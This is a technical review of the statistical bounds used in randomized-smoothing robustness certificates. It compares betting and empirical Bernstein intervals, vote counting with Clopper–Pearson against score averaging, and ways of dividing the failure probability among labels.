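It is hard to credit the empirical Bernstein bound with these gains, for two reasons. First, LVM-RS changes the map, the temperature and the interval together, so we can't tell from the tables how much each change contributed. Second, the formula that Delattre and colleagues print uses ln(2/α) for the winner's lower end and for every other label's upper end, without dividing α among the labels. They describe the bound as symmetric, which is true of each end taken alone, but guaranteeing many ends at once requires a larger logarithm. On CIFAR-10 the missing correction is small compared with the precision that 100,000 draws provide.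 On ImageNet, correcting for 1,000 labels would raise the half-width at V = 0.01 from 0.0057 to 0.0088, and the improvements reported there are small enough for that increase to matter.

The same paper also improves the certificate without changing the interval. When σ = 1, Salman and colleagues limit how fast an expected score can change to about 0.80 per unit of distance, and Delattre and colleagues halve that to 0.40. If the network also has a known Lipschitz constant, they combine that constant with the limit from the noise to get a limit up to 21% below the smaller of the two. With the 5-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.25, the network's constant alone certified 27.18% of images, the noise alone 28.17%, and the combined limit 39.09%.

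### Intervals from betting

At moderate n, the Maurer–Pontil bound is loose mainly because of its last term, which accounts for 0.025 of the 0.039 in the running example. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) avoids this term by not bounding the variance separately.

They test each candidate value μ₀ for the expected score with an imaginary game. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1. Before draw i, the gambler chooses a stake λᵢ, which may depend on the earlier draws but not on the coming one. The draw then multiplies the wealth by

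1 + λᵢ(aᵢ − μ₀).

Stakes between −1/(1 − μ₀) and 1/μ₀ keep the wealth from going negative. If μ₀ is the true expected score, every factor has mean 1, so the expected final wealth is 1 whatever the strategy. By Markov's inequality, the final wealth then reaches 1/α with probability at most α. If μ₀ is wrong, a sensible strategy makes the wealth grow exponentially. The confidence set contains every μ₀ for which the wealth has not reached 1/α.

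Hoeffding's proof fits the same scheme, with e^(s(aᵢ − μ₀) − s²/8) as the factor. Hoeffding's lemma shows that this factor has a mean of at most 1. When the scores have low variance, the mean is below 1, so the gambler bets at unfavourable odds. The betting factor improves on this because its mean is exactly 1 for every score distribution with mean μ₀, so the odds are always fair.

For a two-sided interval, the gambler puts half of the initial wealth on the expected score being above μ₀ and half on its being below. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that this "hedged" game always gives an interval and not a set with holes. For a fixed n they recommend stakes of

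√(2 ln(2/α)/(n · V̂)),

where V̂ is an estimate of the variance from the earlier draws, pulled towards 1/4 at the start. They cap each stake at a half or three quarters of the largest allowed value. A low variance therefore leads to bolder bets, and the gambler needs less evidence to rule out a wrong μ₀.

The effect on the running example is easy to work out for one simple distribution. Suppose the winner scores 0.8 on 500 draws and 1.0 on the other 500, which gives a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.01. With ten labels and two ends, half of the initial wealth has to grow by a factor of 2K/α = 20,000, whose logarithm is 9.90. A constant stake of 0.85 against μ₀ = 0.884 produces a log-wealth of

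500 · ln(1 − 0.0714) + 500 · ln(1 + 0.0986) = 9.98,

which is just enough to exclude that value. The lower end is therefore about 0.016 below the mean. Maurer and Pontil's bound gives 0.039 for the same scores, and the bound for a known variance gives 0.017. If the two scores arrive in mixed order, the recommended rule with the three-quarters cap reaches a stake of about 0.85 within a few dozen draws, so learning the variance along the way costs very little.

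Waudby-Smith and Ramdas plot comparisons on four kinds of simulated data: two-valued with high variance, two-valued with low variance, continuous with evenly spread values, and continuous with concentrated values. They find the betting interval narrower than Hoeffding's, Maurer and Pontil's, and two others in all four cases, most clearly on asymmetric data with low variance. Each curve averages only five random samples, but the differences are large enough that this matters little.

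The advantage over Maurer and Pontil's interval shrinks as n grows. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also derive an empirical Bernstein interval with an explicit formula, and √n times its half-width tends to √(2v ln(2/α)). For Maurer and Pontil's interval the limit is √(2v ln(4/α)), which is about 4% larger at α = 0.001. Most of the benefit therefore comes at hundreds or a few thousand draws, where the last term of Maurer and Pontil's bound is still a large share of its half-width.

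The hedged interval has no explicit formula, so software has to search over values of μ₀. With 1,000 candidate values, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas needed about a quarter of a second on a laptop to compute the intervals for every sample size up to 1,000. That time is negligible for ten labels but would come to about four minutes per image for the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, although a coarser search would be faster and a certificate needs only one end of the interval for each label. The interval also depends on the order of the draws. Averaging the wealth over many random orders removes this dependence, but in their experience it neither helps nor hurts. The same game also yields intervals that are valid at every n at once, so people can decide when to stop as they sample.

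### Use in recent certification work

Classifier certification has been slow to adopt these bounds. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) list Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds as the usual tools for continuous scores, and Clopper–Pearson intervals as the usual tool for votes. They now divide α by the number of labels, which the 2023 formula did not do, and warn that other authors have split α incorrectly.

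Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, applies both empirical Bernstein bounds and the explicit interval of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas to certified radii. Once separate draws have picked the winner, Liang also proposes bounding one quantity instead of K, namely the winner's score minus the largest other score on each draw. The mean of this difference never exceeds the true gap between the expected scores, so a lower limit on the mean is also a valid lower limit on the gap. However, the range doubles from 1 to 2, and the estimate is pessimistic when different labels come second on different draws. In the running example, the average difference could be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with an estimated gap of 0.86. Liang's version of the Maurer–Pontil bound has ln(1/δ) in place of ln(2/δ) and needs the 2 restored to account for estimating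 the variance.

Many recent certificates don't use these bounds because they count votes. Examples include the certificates for Yan and colleagues' 2026 vision transformers and those in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026). The latter paper concerns attacks on the training data and estimates its probabilities from the votes of many separately trained models. The sample mean of the votes determines their sample variance, so measuring the variance adds no information, and the binomial distribution provides an exact interval.

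## Is it better to average scores or to count votes?

Counting votes usually gives a larger certified radius than averaging scores, but it throws away how confident the network was on each draw. To count votes, give the top label of each draw a score of 1 and every other label 0. The expected score of a label is then p, the probability that the label comes top on a single draw. Votes lie between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein bound still apply to them. They also allow a better interval, because the number of votes k that a label receives in n independent draws follows the binomial distribution:

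P(k votes) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k).

The only unknown in this formula is p. Ordinary scores have no such formula, so their intervals must rely on general inequalities.

### The Clopper–Pearson interval

C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published the standard exact interval for a proportion in 1934. If a label receives k of n votes, the lower end of the interval is the value of p at which the probability of k or more votes is α/2. At any smaller p, such a high count would be even less likely. The upper end is the value of p at which the probability of k or fewer votes is α/2.

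The lower end of the interval is above the true p only if k is so high that, under p, a count of k or more has a probability below α/2. The probability of reaching the lowest such count is below α/2, so the probability that the lower end is too high is also below α/2. By the same argument, the upper end is too low with probability below α/2, so the interval misses p with probability at most α.

If a certificate requires only a lower bound on the winning label's probability, it can use all of α for that bound. Statistical software computes the bound from the beta distribution. Cohen and colleagues use a function that returns a two-sided interval, so they pass it 2α and keep the lower end.

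When all n draws agree, the equation for the lower limit is pⁿ = α, so the limit is α^(1/n). No valid method can give a higher limit after a unanimous vote. If one did, p could lie between α^(1/n) and that higher limit. The method would then be wrong whenever the draws were unanimous, which would happen with probability pⁿ, more than α.

The interval is conservative because k is a whole number. The probability of k or more votes changes in jumps as k changes, so it usually can't equal the allowed failure probability exactly. Take the one-sided lower limit with n = 1,000 and α = 0.001. If p is 0.993, the limit is too high only after a unanimous vote, which has a probability of 0.089%, close to the allowed 0.1%. If p is 0.9935, even a unanimous vote gives a limit below p, so the failure probability is zero. (A randomised version of the interval removes this slack.)

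The table compares one-sided lower limits from 1,000 votes at α = 0.001.

| Bound | All 1,000 votes for the winner | 900 votes for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.993 | 0.867 |
| Hoeffding, sharper inequality | 0.993 | 0.861 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.982 | 0.845 |
| Hoeffding, simple formula | 0.941 | 0.841 |

The first column also applies to softmax scores that equal 1 on every draw, except for the Clopper–Pearson row, which requires votes. Hoeffding's sharper inequality gives the same limit for these scores as Clopper–Pearson gives for unanimous votes, because its bound reduces to μⁿ when the sample mean is 1. So the large gap between 0.993 and 0.941 comes mostly from the simple formula, and someone averaging scores could avoid it by using the sharper inequality.

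### How votes change the variance and the means

A score with mean μ has a variance of at most μ(1 − μ), and the variance of a vote with the same mean always equals that maximum. If votes left the means unchanged, counting them would therefore be less precise than averaging scores.

But counting votes instead of averaging scores usually changes the means. In the running example, the winner has a mean score of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.1. It can lose a draw only when its score is 0.5 or less, which is at least 0.4 below the mean. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided relative of Chebyshev's, limits the share of such draws to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.16), or 1 in 17, so the winner receives at least 942 of the 1,000 votes. The Clopper–Pearson lower limit is about 0.915 with 942 votes and 0.993 with all 1,000. Both are higher than the empirical Bernstein lower limit for the scores, 0.870, so votes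 give the higher limit for any distribution of scores with this mean and standard deviation.

With Gaussian noise on the input, the same formula converts the limit into a certified radius for both scores and votes, so a higher limit for the winner means a larger radius. Two extreme cases, again with 1,000 draws and α = 0.001, show how much the choice between scores and votes can matter.

In the first case, the network gives the winner a score of 0.6 and the runner-up 0.3 on every draw. The empirical Bernstein lower limit for the winner's expected score is 0.582. The winner has the top score on every draw, so the lower limit for its share of the votes is 0.993. Counting votes is far better here because the top label is always the same, even though its score is only 0.6.

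The second case has two labels. Label A scores 0.95 on 540 draws and 0.45 on the other 460, so its sample mean is 0.72. The empirical Bernstein lower limit is 0.67, well above one half. Counting votes gives A only 54% of the draws, with a lower limit of about 0.49, so it gives no certificate. Averaging scores works better here because A's winning margins are much larger than its losing margins.

If label A scored 0.95 on 400 draws and 0.45 on the other 600, its mean score would be 0.65, but label B would get 60% of the votes. Averaging scores and counting votes therefore define two different classifiers that can disagree about the same image, so a certificate for one does not certify the other.

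### PixelDP's comparison

Lecuyer and colleagues used softmax scores in their main experiments but also tried votes, which gave higher certified accuracy and slightly lower accuracy under attack. The two measures can move in opposite directions because certified accuracy is a guaranteed minimum, while accuracy under attack is measured against one particular attack.

They give two reasons for the higher certified accuracy. The Clopper–Pearson interval is tighter than the intervals for scores, and counting votes widens the gap between the expected scores, so the robustness check passes more often. They don't measure how much each reason contributes or explain the drop in accuracy under attack.

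The first case above suggests that the separation between labels can matter much more than the width of the interval. With Laplace noise, the perturbation size that the PixelDP check covers is proportional to the logarithm of a ratio, the winner's lower end divided by the highest upper end among the other labels. If the expected scores are exactly 0.6 and 0.3, the ratio is 2, and extra draws cannot raise it. With 1,000 unanimous votes, the winner has at least 0.993 and the others together have at most 0.007, so the ratio is about 144 and the check covers perturbations about seven times as large. A network whose softmax scores are already close to 0 and 1 has less to gain from counting votes.

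### How votes became standard

Vote counting became the usual method after Cohen and colleagues defined the smoothed classifier by votes. For Gaussian noise on the input, they derived the largest radius that the vote probabilities alone can guarantee. Their proof assumes only that the network returns a label, so the method also works when the network's scores aren't available.

Their certification procedure uses 100 draws to guess the winning label, then 100,000 new draws to compute a one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower limit on that label's probability, at α = 0.001. If the limit is one half or less, the procedure abstains. They credit Lecuyer and colleagues for the choice of interval.

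Someone who needs only the prediction can use far fewer draws. A second procedure takes the two labels with the most votes and tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have split those votes so unevenly. If it could, the procedure abstains. Otherwise it returns the leading label, and the probability of returning a label other than the smoothed classifier's true winner is at most α. On ImageNet, with noise of standard deviation 0.25 and α = 0.001, the results were:

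| Draws | Correct label | Wrong label | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Increasing the number of draws from 100 to 10,000 resolves the smoothed classifier's prediction on 11% of the images, but most of those predictions are wrong. The extra draws identify the prediction but don't make it more accurate.

A classifier that counts votes is still trained using scores. Cohen and colleagues would ideally train the network to maximise the probability of a correct vote under noise, but a vote jumps between 0 and 1 and is flat everywhere else, so gradient-based training can't use it to adjust the weights. They instead treat the softmax score as a smooth approximation to the vote. Minimising the usual training loss on noisy images then maximises the average logarithm of the correct label's score. This average is never more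 than the logarithm of the average score, so raising it raises a lower bound on that logarithm.

### The case for keeping scores

Kumar and colleagues object to counting votes because a vote cast with 51% confidence counts as much as one cast with 99%. A label can win 95% of the draws and receive a large certified radius even though the network was barely confident on any of them. They checked this on networks that Cohen and colleagues trained with noise of standard deviation 0.25, and found little correlation between an image's certified radius and its softmax score. Many ImageNet images had low scores and large radii, while some CIFAR-10 images had high scores and small radii.

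A simpler explanation for part of the ImageNet result is that softmax scores tend to be lower with 1,000 labels, and many images have the maximum possible radius. That maximum is about 0.95 in this setting because even a unanimous vote leaves the lower limit below 1. Neither point weakens the objection that the radius is a poor guide to confidence.

An alternative is to certify that the average score stays above a chosen threshold. A simple method is to bound the expected score with Hoeffding's inequality and assume the network is the worst one with that expected score. The worst network gives a score of 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. If every draw gave 0.55, this assumption would be far too pessimistic, because the scores don't split into 0s and 1s.

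Kumar and colleagues therefore use the whole distribution of scores, in four steps.

1. Choose thresholds s₁ < s₂ < … < s_J, spaced so that about the same number of observed scores falls between each pair.
2. For each threshold s, count the share of draws with a score of at least s. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality guarantees, with probability at least 1 − α, that all these shares are within √(ln(2/α)/(2n)) of the true probabilities. This is the same half-width as Hoeffding's, but it covers every threshold at once with no further correction. Subtracting it gives a lower limit p(s).
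3. Work out how far a perturbation of size R could reduce each probability. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the worst case is q(s) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(s)) − R/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian quantity is below z.
4. Add the pieces to get a lower limit on the expected score after the perturbation:

s₁ · q(s₁) + (s₂ − s₁) · q(s₂) + … + (s_J − s_(J−1)) · q(s_J).

Each threshold s turns the score into a yes-or-no vote on whether it is at least s. The sum then rebuilds the average score from these votes, as the PixelDP proof rebuilds an expected score from the probabilities of exceeding each level. A binary search finds the largest R for which the sum stays above the chosen threshold.

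The example with a score of 0.55 on every draw shows the size of the effect. With 100,000 draws and α = 0.001, the three methods give these radii:

| Method | What stays true under perturbation | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score only | Average score above 0.5 | 0.11σ |
| Distribution of scores | Average score above 0.5 | 1.17σ |
| Votes | Label wins most draws | 3.81σ |

Using the distribution multiplies the radius by about ten. Kumar and colleagues point out that the radius would be infinite with exact probabilities, so only the finite number of draws limits it. Votes still give a radius more than three times as large as the one from the distribution. But they would give the same 3.81σ if every score were 0.99, and they can't guarantee that the average score stays above any given level. A diagnostic system that refers uncertain cases to a doctor would need that guarantee.

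Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 100,000 draws per image. It certified clearly more images than the mean-only method, for example at a radius of 0.25. To check whether Hoeffding's inequality caused the gap, they repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with the sample mean itself in place of its lower limit, which is better than any valid interval could do. The mean-only method still mostly certified fewer images. Both methods average scores, so the experiments show how to use scores well but not whether scores certify more images than votes. As with any interval for an expected score, the guarantee doesn't show that the label is correct.

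They also certify the difference between the winner's score and the best rival score on each draw, which Liang later used too. Requiring this difference to stay above zero on average certified slightly more images than requiring an average score above one half.

### Votes and scores side by side

Liang proposes tighter estimates for both kinds of output. For votes, the standard approach computes separate Clopper–Pearson limits for the winner and the runner-up and divides α between them. Liang instead applies the Clopper–Pearson idea directly to the gap between the two labels. The method rules out a candidate gap if every set of vote probabilities with a gap of that size or smaller would produce a result at least as favourable as the observed one with probability below α. To keep the search manageable, it treats all the remaining labels as a single third label.

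On CIFAR-10 the improvement is small for most gap sizes. Liang measures the gap after applying Φ⁻¹ to each probability, which makes it proportional to the certified radius. Liang's method raises certified accuracy from 77.4% to 78.0% at a gap of 0.5 and from 58.2% to 61.4% at 2.5. From 3.0 to 4.5, the standard method certifies nothing, while Liang's certified accuracy stays at 53.8%.

The results at the largest gaps are implausible. The standard method falls to zero because even a unanimous vote supports only a limited gap. Dividing α lowers that maximum slightly, but α^(1/n) is the highest valid lower limit for the winner after a unanimous vote, so a better method can raise the maximum only a little. Certified accuracy that doesn't fall at all between 3.0 and 4.5 suggests that the calculation fails when the runner-up has no votes.

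For softmax scores, Liang tests the single bound on the top label's average lead over its highest-scoring rival. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and 100 draws, bounding this one quantity instead of several raises the share of CIFAR-10 images with a certified gap of at least 0.5 between expected scores from 15.7% to 17.3%. With 500 draws, the gain is smaller, from 32.2% to 32.9%.

Liang reports larger gains from a version that applies Φ⁻¹ to each score before averaging, but this version is flawed. Because Φ⁻¹ curves upwards above one half, the average of the transformed scores can be higher than the transformed average. If half the scores are 0.5 and half are 0.99, the average of the transformed scores is 1.16, while the transformed average is 0.66. The certificate depends on the transformed average, so a lower bound on the average of the transformed scores doesn't support it.

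Liang compares each new method with the standard method for the same kind of output, and doesn't compare votes with scores. The LVM-RS experiments come closer to a direct comparison, but LVM-RS could itself select votes for a given image.

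## Why must the bounds for several labels hold at once, and what does that cost?

A certificate compares the low end of the winning label's interval with the high ends of all the others, so one wrong interval can make it false. Suppose a classifier has ten labels and each gets its own 95% interval, which misses the label's expected score on up to 5% of batches of draws. If no two intervals ever missed on the same batch, at least one would miss on up to 50% of batches. If the misses were independent, at least one would miss on up to 40% of batches, since 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

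With α = 0.001 for each label, as in the running example, the probability that at least one of ten intervals fails is at most 1%. With 1,000 labels, the individual failure probabilities add up to 100%, so there is no longer any guarantee that all the intervals hold at once.

The 40% figure doesn't apply to a real classifier, because the misses are not independent. Each draw produces all K scores together, and they sum to 1, so a batch that overstates one label's score must understate others. With two labels, the scores are a and 1 − a, and the two Hoeffding intervals always miss together, so the probability that at least one misses is the same as for a single interval. With more labels, that probability depends on how the scores vary together, which nobody knows for a neural network. The correction therefore has to work for every kind of dependence.

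### The union bound

Let Fₖ be the event that label k's interval misses μₖ, and let N be the number of intervals that miss on a given batch. N is a sum of K terms, one per label, each equal to 1 if that interval misses and 0 if it doesn't. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, however the terms depend on one another, so

E[N] = P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(F_K).

Markov's inequality gives P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N], and N ≥ 1 means that at least one interval misses. This proves the union bound:

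P(at least one interval misses) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(F_K).

If each interval has a failure probability of α/K, the sum is α. (The shares don't have to be equal, as long as they add up to α.) For Hoeffding's inequality, setting 2e^(−2nt²) equal to α/K and solving for t gives

t = √(ln(2K/α) / (2n)).

Lecuyer and colleagues use this half-width in PixelDP. It covers all the labels of one image, so a claim about many images needs a further correction.

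In the running example, the half-width is 0.062 for one label, 0.070 for ten and 0.085 for 1,000. Multiplying the number of labels by 1,000 widens each interval by only 38%, because Hoeffding's bound on the failure probability falls exponentially in t². For a single label, 2nt² is 7.6. Making the bound 1,000 times smaller adds ln(1,000), or 6.9, which makes 2nt² about 1.9 times as large. The half-width t therefore grows by a factor of √1.9, or 1.38.

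Knowing that the misses were independent would barely help. With ten independent intervals, each missing with probability α/10, the probability of at least one miss would be 0.09996%, compared with 0.1% under the union bound. The union bound is noticeably loose only when the misses tend to coincide, as they do with two labels.

Making all K intervals valid together also lets PixelDP pick the winner from the same draws it uses to compute the intervals. Reusing the draws would normally bias the result, but if every interval contains its label's expected score, then the winner's interval does too, so the choice of winner can't invalidate the certificate.

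### How many bounds does a certificate need?

Validity for all K labels is more than a certificate requires, because the certified radius depends on only two expected scores. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on the input, *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) gives the radius as

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(μ_A) − Φ⁻¹(μ_B)),

where A is the winner and B is its strongest rival. As before, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function. The radius increases with μ_A and decreases with μ_B. A certificate is therefore sound if the lower limit for A is not too high and the upper limit for the rivals is not too low.

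Suppose a separate batch of draws has already picked A, as in the procedure of Cohen and colleagues. The strongest rival B is unknown but fixed, because it depends on the network, the image and the noise distribution, not on the draws used for the intervals.

We compute an upper limit for every rival, each with a failure probability of α/2, and let U be the largest. Since B is one of the rivals, U is at least as high as B's limit, so U can be below μ_B only if B's limit is too, which happens with probability at most α/2. Failures of the other rivals' limits don't matter, because a low limit for a weaker label can't bring U below B's limit. The lower limit for A uses the remaining α/2, so by the union bound, the probability that U or A's limit fails is at most α.

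Each limit is now √(ln(2/α)/(2n)) from its sample mean, regardless of the number of labels. In the running example, that distance is 0.062. If the separate batch for picking the winner uses 100 of the 1,000 draws, leaving 900 for the limits, the distance rises to 0.065. That is still less than the 0.070 for ten labels under PixelDP's correction.

A poor choice of A can prevent the method from issuing a certificate, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee. If A is not the true winner, μ_A ≤ μ_B. Then, with probability at least 1 − α, the lower limit for A is no higher than U, so the method issues no certificate.

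### When two bounds are not enough

The argument fails if we use the same draws to choose the winning label and estimate its score. We are more likely to choose a label whose score the draws happen to overestimate, so the winner's lower limit is more likely to be too high than the limit of a label chosen in advance.

As an extreme case, suppose the network ignores the image and votes for each of ten labels with probability 0.1. For any one label, a lower limit at α/2 is above 0.1 with probability at most 0.05%. If any of the ten limits is too high, the limit for the label with the most votes is too high as well, because all ten labels have the same true probability. Two limits almost never fail on the same batch, so the limit for the label with the most votes fails nearly ten times as often as the limit for a label chosen in advance.

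In this example the mistake doesn't produce a false certificate, because the upper limits of the other nine labels are also well above 0.1. But a proof can't rely on this for every distribution of scores, so the lower limits of all K labels must hold at once.

The upper limits still don't need the full correction. The chosen label's strongest rival is the label with the second-largest expected score if the draws pick the true winner, and the true winner otherwise. So only these two labels' upper limits matter, and which two labels they are doesn't depend on the draws. One valid split of α gives each lower limit α/(2K) and each upper limit α/4. With 1,000 labels, the running example then has a lower limit 0.085 below the winner's mean and upper limits 0.064 above the rivals' means, while PixelDP's correction uses 0.085 for both.

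A different mistake is to pick both the winner and the runner-up from the separate batch, and then bound only that one rival. Suppose the true vote probabilities are 0.65 for the winner and 0.20 and 0.15 for two rivals. In 100 draws, the weaker rival gets more votes than the stronger one roughly one time in five. If the method then bounds only the weaker rival using 10,000 new draws, its upper limit is typically about 0.16, well below the stronger rival's true probability of 0.20. The resulting radius is about 0.66σ, larger than the 0.61σ that the true probabilities give. The failure probability is therefore about 20% instead of 0.1%, and more estimation draws don't reduce it.

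### The dispute over splitting α in two

Researchers disagree about whether α/2 per bound is valid. Delattre and colleagues (2025) call this split erroneous and say that it breaks the Bonferroni correction. As examples, they cite *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (Voracek and Hein, 2023), which derives certificates for perturbations measured by the sum of the absolute pixel changes, and *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024).

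Delattre and colleagues consider a procedure that computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for every label from the votes. The winner is the label with the highest lower end, and the runner-up is the label with the highest upper end among the rest. Those two ends then go into the formula for the radius. The same draws are therefore used both to choose the two labels and to bound their probabilities. Delattre and colleagues give each interval a failure probability of α divided by the number of labels. They argue that α/2 would be wrong because the intervals for all the labels would no longer be jointly valid.

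Voráček describes a different method, which takes the winner as given and splits α between a lower limit for its probability and an upper limit for the runner-up's. The true runner-up is unknown, so he uses the label with the second most votes. If that label is not the true runner-up, it has at least as many votes as the true runner-up, so its upper limit is at least as high and the certificate remains valid. This is another form of the argument about U above. With the same number of draws and the same share of α for every rival, the upper limit rises with the number of votes, so the rival with the most votes always has the largest limit.

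Voráček's argument is correct if separate draws pick the winner. He applies the union bound to two events, which requires no assumption about how the vote counts depend on one another. When he discusses the split, he doesn't say which draws pick the winner. If the same draws pick it, his argument has the gap described above, and the lower limits need a larger correction.

A certificate with a fixed winner needs only two limits to hold, not all the intervals at once, so the counterexample from Delattre and colleagues doesn't affect it. They describe the counterexample as a calculation with a multinomial distribution, the joint distribution of several labels' vote counts. Without a proper correction, the probability they compute can fall below 1 − α. They correctly conclude that intervals for several labels can fail together too often, as the ten equally likely labels above also show.

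The objection therefore applies only to procedures that pick the winning label and estimate its score from the same draws, not to every certificate that splits α in two. Whether it applies to Voracek and Hein depends on whether they reuse draws in this way. Even for the procedure that Delattre and colleagues describe, dividing α by the number of labels is sufficient but stricter than necessary, because only two of the upper limits matter.

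The same reasoning weakens a criticism of the LVM-RS method, which uses α for every bound without dividing it. If the method's preliminary batch of draws also selects the winning label, α needs to be divided only by 2, not by the number of labels. In the earlier ImageNet calculation, this would raise the half-width from 0.0057 to 0.0060, rather than to 0.0088.

### Bounding every rival by what the winner leaves

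A simpler approach doesn't split α. The scores sum to 1, so no rival's expected score can exceed 1 − μ_A. If L is a valid lower limit for the winner, then 1 − L is a valid upper limit for every rival, so the winner's limit can use all of α. This is equivalent to merging all the rivals into one label, which is how Cohen and colleagues certify images. Voráček points out that this is still the usual protocol, even though the standard test sets have ten or 1,000 labels.

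The one-against-rest shortcut fails when the winner's expected score is 1/2 or less. A correct lower limit L is then at most 1/2, so 1 − L is at least as large as L and no certificate can be issued, however many draws there are. Suppose the winner has a sample mean of 0.45 and no rival has more than 0.10. With 1,000 draws and a winner fixed in advance, a lower limit of 0.388 for the winner and an upper limit of 0.162 for the rivals give a radius of 0.35σ. The shortcut gives no certificate because it treats the other 0.55 as if a single rival had all of it.

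It also gives a smaller radius when the winner's score is well above 1/2 but several other labels share the remainder. In the running example, the runner-up has 0.04 of the remaining 0.10. For Gaussian noise added to the input, Hoeffding's inequality gives the following results for the same two sample means. The rows with a fixed winner assume that the winner was chosen using separate draws.

| Method | Winner's lower limit | Highest limit for a rival | Radius |
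|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP's correction, 1,000 labels | 0.815 | 0.125 | 1.02σ |
| PixelDP's correction, 10 labels | 0.830 | 0.110 | 1.09σ |
| Fixed winner, α split in two | 0.838 | 0.102 | 1.13σ |
| Fixed winner, one against the rest | 0.841 | 0.159 | 1.00σ |

The shortcut uses all of α for the winner, which raises the winner's lower limit by only 0.003, but it also treats the rivals as one label, which raises their upper limit by 0.057. Its radius here is therefore slightly smaller than PixelDP's, even though PixelDP corrects for 1,000 labels.

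Voráček compares the two approaches on CIFAR-10 with noise of standard deviation 1. The average certified radius is 0.50 with the shortcut and 0.61 when the runner-up has its own limit. He also varies the fraction of α that goes to the winner and finds no significant effect, as one would expect from the logarithm in the formula. The difference between the two averages therefore comes almost entirely from how the rivals' scores are bounded.

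The two limits can be combined without increasing the probability of error. If the winner's lower limit L is valid, then 1 − L is a valid upper limit for every rival, so a certificate can use the smaller of 1 − L and the highest of the rivals' own limits. The certificate can then be weaker than the one from the shortcut alone only because L uses α/2 instead of α.

### Bounding the difference between two scores

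A certificate can also bound the gap μ_A − μ_B directly. For each rival, we subtract its score from the winner's on every draw, average the differences, and compute a lower bound on the expected difference. We then keep the smallest of these bounds.

If the winner is fixed in advance, each of these limits can have a failure probability of α. The smallest limit is never higher than the limit for the strongest rival, so it exceeds the true gap only if the strongest rival's limit fails. Because we only have to control that one failure, we don't need to divide α between the winner and the runner-up or among the labels.

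The drawback, as with Liang's single bound, is that the range in Hoeffding's inequality doubles. In the running example, the limit is 0.118 below the average difference of 0.86, so the guaranteed gap is 0.742. Separate limits for the two labels at α/2 each give 0.737, so the improvement is only 0.005.

An empirical Bernstein bound gains more, because it uses the variance of the difference. If the top two scores are uncorrelated, the sample variance of their difference is 0.02 and the lower limit is 0.053 below the average difference. In the worst case, where every increase in the winner's score comes with an equal decrease in the runner-up's, the variance is 0.04 and the limit is 0.060 below the average. Combining separate empirical Bernstein limits at α/2 would put it 0.065 below. If the two scores rise and fall together, the variance of the difference is smaller still, which tightens the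 bound on the difference but not the separate limits.

Liang's bound is pessimistic when different labels come second on different draws. Comparing the winner with one rival at a time also avoids this problem. With Hoeffding's inequality, the resulting limit is never lower than Liang's on the same draws.

The gap alone doesn't determine the Gaussian radius, because the same gap gives a larger radius when the scores are close to 0 or 1. For a gap of g, the radius is smallest when the two scores are equally far from 1/2, so the guaranteed value is

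R = σ · Φ⁻¹((1 + g)/2).

With g = 0.742 this is 1.13σ, the same to two decimal places as the result from separate Hoeffding limits. So the two methods work about equally well for this certificate, unless the variance of the difference is small enough for an empirical Bernstein bound to help.

### Grouping the labels before estimating

Delattre and colleagues propose another method, class partitioning, which works with votes and divides α among a few groups of labels instead of all the labels.

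1. Take a small batch of selection draws and count the votes. The label with the most votes is the winner, the label with the second most is the runner-up, and all the remaining labels form one merged group.
2. If the merged group has more votes than the runner-up, take out its most popular label and make that label a group of its own. Repeat until the merged group has no more votes than the runner-up.
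3. Fix the groups, and count them, including the winner. Call the number c.
4. Take a larger batch of new draws and count the votes for each group.
5. Compute a lower Clopper–Pearson limit for the winner and an upper limit for every other group, each with a failure probability of α/c.
6. Put the winner's lower limit and the highest of the upper limits into the formula for the radius.

Suppose the selection draws give six labels 60, 15, 10, 8, 4 and 3 votes, and no other label gets any. The merged group starts with 10 + 8 + 4 + 3 = 25 votes, more than the runner-up's 15. Taking out the label with 10 votes leaves 15, which no longer exceeds the runner-up's count, so the process stops. This leaves four groups, so each limit gets α/4. If the classifier has 1,000 labels, correcting for all of them would give each limit α/1,000.

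The method is valid because a label's vote probability can't exceed its group's, so an upper limit for a group is also an upper limit for every label in it. If the selection draws give a poor estimate of the merged group's size, its upper limit may be high and the radius smaller, but this can't make the certificate false. The method also avoids the mistake of bounding only a runner-up picked earlier, because every rival label belongs to a group with an upper limit.

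In their main experiment, Delattre and colleagues used 500 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, which they trained with noise of standard deviation 0.5. They took 100 selection draws and 10,000 estimation draws per image, with α = 0.001. Their method typically produced three to five groups and added no computation beyond running the network. They compared it with a correction for all 1,000 labels and with the one-against-rest shortcut.

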